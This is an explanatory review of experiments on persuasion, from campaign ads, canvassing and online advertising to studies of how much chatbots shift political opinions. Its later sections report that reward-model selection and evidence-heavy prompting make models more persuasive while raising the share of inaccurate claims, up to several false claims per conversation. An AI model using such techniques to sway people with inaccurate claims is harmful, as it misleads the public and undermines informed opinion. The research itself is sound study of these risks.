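For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a new sample watched either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.049 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.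 Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans or between contested and safe states.

The weekly estimates still varied a lot, mostly by chance. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the significant ones, readers would have seen one large success and three advertisements that backfired. Theorists could then have invented reasons why those four were special. The large success was an effect of a little over 0.4 on the five-point scale (the paper printed 0.5, which a later *Errata* note corrects).

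*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used enough data to separate real differences from chance. It included every relevant test that the ad-testing company Swayable ran for campaigns in 2018 and 2020, a total of 146 experiments with 617 video advertisements and about 500,000 people. Campaigns could not withhold disappointing results, so selective publication cannot have distorted the averages.

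The average advertisement raised support for its candidate by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidential level and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Most of these are points on a scale where participants rated how likely they were to vote for someone, although Hewitt and colleagues call them percentage points. Counting supporters instead gave similar results. The 2018 figure is the least reliable, because the analysis dropped "no opinion" answers, which people who had watched a campaign advertisement were less likely to give than the control group. All the advertisements supported Democrats, and four of the authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

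After removing chance variation, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the ads' true effects had standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the three sets of races, or about half the average effect. An ad two standard deviations above the mean is therefore roughly twice as persuasive as a typical one, with an effect of about 1.5 points instead of 0.8 in a presidential race.

Nobody seems to know in advance which advertisements those will be. Research assistants coded each video for features that academics or consultants consider important, such as tone, messenger and whether it contained new facts. Across 39 comparisons between elections, the only feature that consistently predicted success was being "pushy". In 2020, pushy advertisements improved people's opinion of the candidate more than other advertisements did, but they had no such advantage in changing voting intentions. Features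 that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, so a campaign that wants the best advertisement has to test several.

### Why candidate choice moves less than policy opinion

Campaign contact has larger effects when the choices on the ballot have no party labels. In Kalla and Broockman's review, contact about ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a policy, had an average effect of 3.2 percentage points (1.4 to 5.0). In primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, the average was 4.5 points, although the interval (−1.4 to 10.4) includes zero.

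Once voters know a candidate's party, most other information about the candidate is redundant. Americans' views on issues now match their party's so closely that few voters would find a reason to defect even if they learned more about the candidates. On an obscure policy, people have no party label to follow and know little, so a single argument may be much of what they have heard about it.

In the North Carolina trial, canvassers talked with voters about the presidential and Senate races and, on the same visit, left flyers about the governor's race and a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race. The conversations had no detectable effect. The flyer raised support for the recommended judge by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points (standard error 4 points). Some voters may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey.

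How much voters already know about a candidate affects how easily messages persuade them, even within the same race. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign. The researchers told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that messages about Joe Biden were much more persuasive than messages about Donald Trump, about whom voters already knew more. Broockman told The Ringer that people are easier to persuade about things they know less about. Party loyalty can't fully explain why the messages about Trump were less persuasive, because it should have made the messages about Biden fail too.

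Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out, which further reduces their effect on the election result because only the difference between the two sides' efforts changes the margin. This does not explain the null results in the field experiments. An opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group cannot aim a reply at them alone, so the treatment and control groups hear the same counter-arguments.

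### Deep canvassing

The strongest evidence that conversation can produce lasting change comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters instead of relying on arguments. Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested it in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, which reports three randomised experiments where 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters.

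One experiment in Tennessee and California in 2018 tested conversations with voters about immigrants without legal status. In the full version, canvassers told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They asked voters to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion, and then presented arguments. A shorter version had the arguments but no stories. A control group had a brief conversation about something else.

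The full version moved an index of attitudes by d = 0.08, while the arguments alone moved it by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. On the policy questions, the full version had an effect of 0.11 after a week and 0.08 in a survey three to six months later, so around 70% of the effect remained. The share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the arguments-only ones 5, so the extra time could have contributed to the difference. However, Kalla and Broockman did not find that longer conversations worked better in their second experiment.

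The other two experiments concerned prejudice against transgender people. The effect was 0.08 in person and 0.04 by phone. An earlier trial on the same subject, with 501 voters in South Florida, had found an effect of 0.16. The comparison is imperfect because the canvassers, places and scripts differed, but the larger experiments found smaller effects, as in the research on nudges.

The effects of deep canvassing therefore seem to last much longer than those of ordinary campaign contact, even on immigration, which was prominent in the news when the trial ran during the 2018 midterm campaign. But deep canvassing changed opinions about groups and policies, not votes for candidates. With the standard deviation of 30 used earlier, a d of 0.08 is 2.4 scale points.

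### From campaigns to AI

The small effects of professional campaigns are fairly strong evidence that AI will also achieve little in one case, changing votes in a well-covered contest between two parties. Party labels, what voters already know and the decay of early effects all limit persuasion there, whoever is doing the persuading. Conversation alone does not overcome these obstacles. Working America's canvassers talked with voters face to face about an issue the voter had chosen, and had no detectable effect near the election. Later experiments compare chatbots directly with campaign advertisements.

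Better advertisements would probably not change that picture much. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a campaign with $5 million to spend, assuming that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. The campaign gains 25,000 votes without testing, and about 40,000, at about $124 each, if it makes several advertisements, tests them and shows the best one. They assumed that each advertisement costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per participant to test. AI could cut the cost of making advertisements to almost nothing, but the tests would still need real people. They also assumed that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between surveys and the field, which they say nobody has tested.

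The inference is much weaker for influence that accumulates. Most of the field experiments measure the effect of one additional contact, and Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up to something that matters. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an eight-month programme of online advertising and found no average effect on turnout, which is a different outcome from candidate choice. None of these studies tested anything like an assistant that people consult every day and trust on other subjects.

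The inference also doesn't cover subjects on which people have no settled view, where ordinary mail and canvassing already work. On these subjects, AI's main advantage would be the number of conversations it can hold. Each deep canvasser talked with about 30 voters on average, a limit that doesn't apply to a chatbot. But human canvassers are better at starting conversations. In the immigration experiment, they reached 30% of the voters on their lists, all of whom had already agreed to take surveys. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement talked with the chatbot.

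## Commercial advertising and psychological targeting

Advertising reaches people far more cheaply than canvassing does, and online companies can often record what each viewer buys afterwards. American firms spent about $256 billion on advertising in 2019. But they mostly don't know what they get for the money, because an advertisement can be profitable even if its effect is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in what people buy.

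*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large field experiments in which major US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online advertisements. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on that spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can run from a 50% loss to a 50% profit.

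### Small effects in noisy sales

Lewis and Rao's 2013 draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, works through the arithmetic for a typical retail campaign that lasts two weeks and costs 14 cents per person. The retailer keeps half of each dollar of sales as gross profit, so it needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even and 35 cents to earn a 25% return. In that time the average person spends $7 with the retailer, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

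The standardised effect of this very successful campaign is 0.35 ÷ 75, or 0.0047. That is about a ninth of the effect of the average government nudge. In an experiment with n people in each group, the expected result, measured in standard errors from zero, is:

**d × √(n ÷ 2)**

An experiment with a million people in each group would detect the effect reliably, because the result is 3.3 standard errors from zero. With 100,000 in each group, the result is 1.04 standard errors from zero, and the experiment would miss the effect about three times in four.

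This only establishes whether the advertisement had any effect. To learn whether it made money, the retailer must distinguish 35 cents of extra sales from the 28 cents needed to break even. That 7-cent difference is a fifth of the full 35 cents, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people. For a difference of three standard errors, the retailer would need about 21 million people in each group instead of about 830,000. Telling a 10% return from breaking even would take about 129 million in each group, and the two groups together would include roughly every adult in the United States.

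The real experiments had the same problem. Lewis and Rao calculated that nine of the 25 would probably have failed to detect any effect from an advertisement that broke even, and only three could reliably have distinguished a 50% return from breaking even. They caution that small firms and new products may be different, since a new product has few existing sales to create noise.

An experiment on AI persuasion with 5,000 participants has practically no chance of detecting an effect of 0.0047. A null result from such an experiment can rule out large effects on the average person, but not the small effects that make advertising profitable.

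### Comparisons without random assignment

Many companies measure an advertisement's effect by comparing people who saw it with people who did not, instead of running an experiment. This overstates the effect because advertisers target likely buyers, who would have bought more anyway. In 2008 the president of comScore, a measurement firm, called this method straightforward in *Harvard Business Review* and used it to report a 300% improvement.

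Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each new customer brings $30 of profit. The advertiser breaks even if one viewer in 6,000 becomes a customer because of it. If 5.5% of viewers would have bought the product anyway, compared with 5% of everyone else, that difference is 30 times the break-even effect. (Lewis and Rao, whose example this is, say 600 times, which requires a difference of 10 percentage points.)

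*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) measured the effect of search advertising at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its links above the ordinary results. When eBay stopped paying for searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the traffic from those advertisements came through the free link instead. For other searches, eBay switched off its Google advertisements in some American media markets and kept them running elsewhere. Conventional analysis of its sales data had implied a return of more than 1,600%, but the experiment found a return of −63%. The advertisements did bring in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have come to eBay anyway.

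Even with Facebook's data, which are some of the best available, standard non-experimental methods can badly misjudge the effects of advertising. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, checked these methods against 15 randomised experiments on Facebook. In half of the experiments, every method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. The methods usually overestimated it. People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online, and Facebook's system favours users who are predicted to respond. Rival advertisers' bids also affect who sees each advertisement.

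In *Close Enough*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They used two methods to make viewers and non-viewers comparable. The first, matching, groups people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. The second, double machine learning, also predicts how likely each person was to buy, then estimates the relationship between exposure and buying that the predictions don't explain. The table gives the median increase over what people would have done without the advertisement.

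| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In the final version of the paper, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) report a median error of 62 percentage points for the final steps, about ten times the median true effect of 6%. They think the methods may keep failing until platforms save details of the auction for each ad they show. Estimates of a propaganda campaign's influence that compare people who saw its posts with people who did not have the same bias, and usually rely on much poorer data.

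### Television advertising for 288 brands

Uncontrolled comparisons and selective publication can inflate the effects reported across a whole literature. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) avoided selective publication by choosing 288 established brands of packaged goods under a fixed rule, applying one method to all of them and reporting every estimate.

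Shapiro and colleagues measured elasticity, the percentage change in present and future sales when advertising rises by 1%. They found a median of 0.014 and a mean of 0.023, whereas earlier reviews of published estimates had reported averages above 0.15. A brand that doubles its advertising would sell about 1% more at an elasticity of 0.014 and about 11% more at 0.15. Two thirds of the study's estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This was not because noise obscured large effects, since the median was even lower, at 0.0085, among brands with enough data for a 50% chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05.

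Shapiro and colleagues used existing differences in when and where television advertisements ran, rather than a randomised experiment. Firms buy television time mostly in bulk and long in advance, so the exact week and city in which an advertisement runs are partly arbitrary. The researchers also compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets, where similar customers see different amounts of advertising, and got nearly identical results.

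Older randomised evidence also supports a low figure. In the 1980s, researchers used cable systems to show different amounts of advertising to different households, and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products. These results were almost certainly not selected for their size, so selective publication and weak controls probably explain much of the difference between 0.05 and the reviews' 0.15. The further drop to 0.023 may reflect a real decline in television's influence since then.

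With a profit margin of 30%, the median brand lost 88% of what it spent on an average week of advertising. The results were better when a brand's whole advertising schedule was compared with no advertising at all. About a third of brands made money on it, and for 58% the estimate was too uncertain to tell profit from loss. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers overspend partly because they fear for their jobs if their campaigns prove unprofitable, and partly because they believe inflated estimates. Shoppers already knew all these brands, so the results resemble those for well-known political candidates and may not apply to unknown products.

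### Psychological targeting

An advertisement could still work much better than these averages when it suits the person who sees it. Psychological targeting matches a message to someone's personality, which is usually inferred from their online behaviour.

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked pages popular with extraverts or with introverts. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, each audience saw both an advertisement written for extraverts and one written for introverts. Across the study's three campaigns, which reached more than 3.5 million people, advertisements matched to the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or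 generic ones.

The 50% is a relative increase in a tiny purchase rate. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. If half of those people saw a matched advertisement and were 50% more likely to buy, matching produced about 78 extra purchases, or one for every 20,000 people who saw a matched advertisement. That could be valuable to a retailer, but it is very far from control over what people do.

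Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) argued in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the comparison wasn't a true randomised experiment. The original researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected who within each audience saw which advertisement, based partly on who was likely to respond. The people who saw the matched advertisements may therefore have already been more likely to buy.

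Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their design excludes the simplest version of the objection, that the software found better customers for one advertisement than for the other. That advertisement would then sell more to both audiences, and its advantage would cancel out when the researchers compared matched with mismatched pairs. The advantage would remain if the software was especially good at finding buyers for the matched pairs, for instance by showing the extraverts' advertisement to the most sociable part of the extraverted audience.

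The possibility of bias is hard to dismiss. Across Gordon and colleagues' 663 advertising experiments, the median non-experimental estimate for purchases was still 59 percentage points above the median experimental result after adjusting for thousands of user characteristics. Those estimates compared viewers with non-viewers, whereas Matz and colleagues compared two sets of viewers, so the bias in their study could be much smaller. But even a small bias could produce 78 purchases among 3.1 million people. It is plausible that matching ads to personality increases purchases, but the size of the effect is unknown.

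Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made psychological targeting notorious. The academic Aleksandr Kogan supplied it with Facebook data he had collected through a personality quiz, which also gathered information about the friends of people who took it. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then Donald Trump's, and advertised its ability to profile voters.

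Although the misuse of data is well established, the company's influence on voters is not. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the company and reported to Parliament in 2020 that its methods were mostly familiar and relied on commonly available technology. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the accuracy of its models and worried that its marketing overstated its work. No public experiment has measured whether its messages changed any votes. Even if personality profiles help, the company would still have faced the same obstacles that left ordinary campaign contact with almost no effect in general elections.

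### Experiments on political advertising across whole platforms

Most field experiments test one campaign's messages while participants still see everyone else's. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, instead replaced all political advertisements in some volunteers' feeds with non-political ones. The replacement lasted for the final six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The sample included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta, which owns both platforms, collaborated on the study but could not block publication.

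The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, opinions of the candidates, donations or turnout. Allcott and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 0.024 standard deviations in how favourably people viewed Trump, which is about 0.7 scale points using the earlier standard deviation of 30.

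For another group of Facebook users, the researchers removed only advertisements targeted with the advertiser's own data, such as lists of supporters or visitors to a campaign's website. This cut presidential advertisements from 4.7 to 0.55 a week. Support for Trump rose slightly in this group, but the change was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Removing every political advertisement produced no such rise.

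These results are better evidence of how campaigns used targeting than of the most it could achieve. Campaigns showed presidential advertisements mainly to their own side's supporters. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds. The experiment also covered only the final weeks of the campaign, and earlier field experiments suggest that persuasion is hardest then.

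The turnout experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues was a stronger test of sustained persuasion. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on advertisements against Trump and for Biden. It targeted voters in five battleground states whom it had modelled as persuadable and not very well informed. The average person in the treatment group received 754 advertisements, so the experiment is less open to the common complaint that doses in field experiments are too small.

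The average effect on turnout was statistically indistinguishable from zero (−0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12), but it may combine two small effects in opposite directions. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.036), and Aggarwal and colleagues could not observe how people voted. Some Trump supporters may have changed their minds and stayed at home, or the advertisements may only have made them less enthusiastic.

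Acronym spent $4.46 per targeted voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. If the 0.4-point increase is real, each additional voter among the Biden leaners cost roughly $1,100. Based on their results, Aggarwal and colleagues find it implausible that Russia's Facebook advertisements, which cost about $150,000, decided the 2016 election by changing who turned out. At Acronym's spending per person, $150,000 would cover about 34,000 people, and a 0.4-point effect would change turnout by about 135 voters. This calculation leaves out Russia's unpaid posts.

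### How tiny effects can pay

Like fraud, advertising can be profitable even when its average effect is tiny. In the earlier example, an advertisement costs half a cent to show, so showing it to a million people costs $5,000. If it turns 250 of them (0.025%) into customers without affecting the rest, and each customer brings $30 of profit before advertising costs, the advertiser makes $7,500, a 50% return.

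Political advertising may work the same way. Allcott and colleagues estimated that each $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook gained its party 14 net votes, with an interval from −1 to 30. Another study had estimated about six votes per $1,000 for television. The interval for donations ran from −$0.83 to $2.21 per dollar spent on Facebook. The experiment found no detectable effect on votes or donations, but the advertisements could still have been anything from a waste of money to an excellent investment. Evidence that advertising has little influence on the public is therefore a poor reason to expect propagandists or fraudsters to stop buying it.

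AI makes advertisements much cheaper to write, but it doesn't reduce the cost of showing them. Campaigns paid about $25 per thousand showings on Facebook in 2020, regardless of what the advertisement cost to produce. AI would therefore make advertising much more cost-effective only if AI-written advertisements also worked better.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) reports a ten-week trial by Meta involving nearly 35,000 advertisers. Some advertisers got a language model trained using data on which past advertisements had attracted clicks, and others got an earlier model trained to imitate good examples. The new model raised the click-through rate by 6.7% compared with the earlier one (p = 0.03). The trial assigned advertisers to the models at random, so Facebook's choice of viewers does not bias the result, though it is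 part of the measured effect. The trial did not compare either model with human writers or establish whether the extra clicks led to purchases.

If purchases rose as much as clicks, the campaign in the example would win about 267 customers per million people instead of 250. Those 17 extra customers would raise its profit by a fifth, from $2,500 to about $3,000.

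## What makes chatbots more persuasive in a study of 77,000 people

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations with chatbots change political opinions and which features of the chatbot matter most. In three preregistered experiments, adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The 707 positions were politically balanced and covered subjects from healthcare to national security. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 scale points, and by 15.2 among people who had disagreed at the start. Campaign advertisements moved voting intentions by about 1 to 2 points in the earlier survey experiments, though opinions on policies are easier to change than choices between candidates.

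Participants were recruited through Prolific and rated their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. They received a fixed fee and could stop after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the groups' final opinions, adjusted for their initial opinions. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once. Fewer than 4% dropped out after random assignment, and the main results held when the researchers assumed that none of these people had changed their minds.

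### Conversations and fixed messages

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking with it. A message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, a message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. The paper reports that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, although its own figures imply about 48% for GPT-4o.

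A month later, 36% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. About half of the static message's effect remained, which nearly erased conversation's advantage. In the set that included both, 3.2 points remained from the conversation and 3.0 from the message, with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.8, so the true difference could be a point or so. But a persuader who cares about opinions next month has little reason to prefer conversation, since it is much easier to get someone to read 200 words than to chat for nine minutes. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14% of AI's effect remained after a median of ten months.

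### What each change added

The researchers also varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. The table shows how many scale points each change added, next to the effect without that change.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Later version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
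| Reward model, proprietary models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 7.3 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 |

### Model size and the scaling line

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation its developer used in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. So that differences in later training wouldn't distort the comparison, they trained open models, which anyone can download and retrain, on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, moved it by 8.7.

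Across all the models, open and proprietary, each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). The researchers put the effect of the frontier models of early 2025 at 10.6 points, so the predicted effect of a model with *k* times as much compute is:

**10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(k)**

A hundredfold increase in compute (a base-10 logarithm of 2) adds about 3.2 points, raising the effect from 10.6 to 13.8. Doubling the effect from 10.6 to 21.2 would take more than four million times as much compute. If this trend holds, bigger models will become more persuasive, but the gains will be slow and extremely expensive.

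There are several reasons not to trust the line that far. The slope depends heavily on the open models, for which it was 1.83. Among models developers had trained further in their own ways, it was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. xAI's Grok-3, probably the largest model in the study, had an effect of 9.1 points, below the line's value of about 11.3. The sizes of Grok-3 and the other proprietary models are outside estimates.

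The gains may also shrink as models grow. Llama 405B used nearly six times the compute of Llama 70B but was only 0.75 points more persuasive, about half the gain implied by the trend across the open models. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models, but a curve also predicted the open models' results slightly better than a straight line did. The researchers kept the line because the improvement was not statistically significant. A linear trend can't continue indefinitely anyway, because the scale stops at 100 and people who already agree have little room to move.

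In the 2026 expert-persuader experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points in the first two studies. This is almost exactly the prediction for a hundredfold increase in compute, but other features of the studies could also have raised the effect. Every model had instructions to use facts and evidence, which added 2.3 points in the 2025 experiments. The conversations were also longer, at a median of 14 minutes, and covered ten positions that champion debaters had picked as the easiest to argue for. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks two Claude models first and puts the older GPT-4o in the same group as GPT-5.4, which suggests that newer models aren't much more persuasive simply because they are newer.

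A closer comparison does suggest that newer models are more persuasive. In the 2025 experiment on tuition fees for immigrants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support by about 13 percentage points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same policy with Claude Sonnet 4, which raised support by 22 points. The new audience probably wasn't easier to persuade, because a video of a human advocate, which had roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2025 experiment, raised support by only 13.5 points in the new one.

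Gains in persuasiveness need not come from larger models. In both of their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. This consistent ranking may reflect how each company trains its models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a strong correlation between a model's general capability and its success at persuasion, but capability depends on both size and later training.

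### Training a model to persuade

After pre-training, developers train a model further, for example to follow instructions. This post-training can affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be equally large. On the scaling line, that gain corresponds to a 160-fold increase in compute. OpenAI does not disclose what it changed, so it's unclear from the experiment which part of the training was responsible.

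Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods of their own. In the simpler one, supervised fine-tuning, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made almost no difference to how persuasive the models were.

The more successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved, so that it could predict that movement from the conversation up to any given point. When the chatbot talked with a new person, it drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This process did not change the chatbot itself, so the whole gain came from selecting among its replies.

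If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a normal curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model picks the best one only some of the time, so the expected gain on each reply is:

**1.6 × s × r**

Here *s* is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the drafts, and *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the drafts' true persuasiveness. If the drafts are nearly identical, *s* is close to zero and even a perfect reward model adds almost nothing. This may be why the method added 2.32 points to open models but only 0.63 to proprietary ones, whose drafts varied less.

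With a reward model, the small Llama 8B was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a laptop, without the safeguards that companies build into their products. Getting the data would be the hard part, because the reward model needs tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions have been measured. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported this research, does not allow its researchers to share transcripts with outsiders, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

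### Information and accuracy

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight prompts chosen at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The other seven each recommended a technique, such as storytelling or appealing to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive prompt told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. But Chen and colleagues later found that this prompt makes some newer models more persuasive and others less so.

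Deep canvassing, which had the most durable effects in the field experiments with human canvassers, did worse than the basic prompt. This doesn't show that the technique is poor, because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, people may not feel that it is listening, and this comparison used opinions measured straight after the conversation.

The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among proprietary models. The later study by Hackenburg and colleagues found an even closer relationship between the number of claims and persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

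However, the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not the number of claims the chatbot made. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer or more confident, which could explain part of the effect. When Chen and colleagues compared individual conversations, those with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. This comparison could miss a real effect, though, because a model may produce more evidence for people who resist.

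Many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample against the ratings of professional fact-checkers, which agreed closely (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. But most of the changes that increased persuasion lowered accuracy:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (scale points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
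|---|---|---|
| Later version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 | +4.9 |

Prompting for facts and evidence also reduced accuracy. With this prompt, 62% of the claims by the later version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The model made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten.

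Most of the evidence suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than facts, even though an invented statistic can be as striking as the argument requires. When the researchers told Llama 405B to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it became no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false claims did not have larger persuasive effects.

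The errors therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims. A model that must keep producing evidence for one side of an argument probably runs out of solid facts and moves on to doubtful ones. The reward model doesn't prevent this, because it scores replies only on how far they are likely to move opinion. Participants don't seem to prevent it either. In the later experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Checking each claim would not remove the problem entirely, because accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out.

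To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective model, training, prompt and personalisation. They used one part of the data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive and another part to measure the effect, because picking the best results from hundreds of combinations would have favoured lucky ones. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven per conversation, were inaccurate. An ordinary conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

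### Personalisation

Personalisation increased the chatbots' persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the data to the reward model. The second and third methods added nine further details, such as age, education and party. Cambridge Analytica's reputation rested on a similar idea, that a persuader who knows someone's personality can find the argument that works on them.

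Personalisation can help only if different arguments work on different people. If an argument about cost moves everyone by 8 points and an argument about fairness moves everyone by 6, the persuader should use the cost argument on everybody. The small gain from personalisation suggests that people differ less in what persuades them than promoters of microtargeting have assumed. The ordinary chatbot was also hard to beat, because it could already respond to whatever the person wrote.

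Other researchers have reported larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes personalisation as a decisive factor, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) with 900 participants. GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it knew personal details about its audience, or 81% higher odds of persuading than a human without such details. But GPT-4 and the human differed in more than the information they had, so this comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from personalisation.

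Earlier results on personalising AI-written messages are also mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues count Salvi's work and a 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, among the studies that emphasise the power of personalisation, and Hackenburg and Margetts, who tested political microtargeting with GPT-4, among those that found limited effects or none. Some of the disagreement may come from what each study compares, because a tailored message has a bigger advantage over one tailored to somebody else than over a good general argument.

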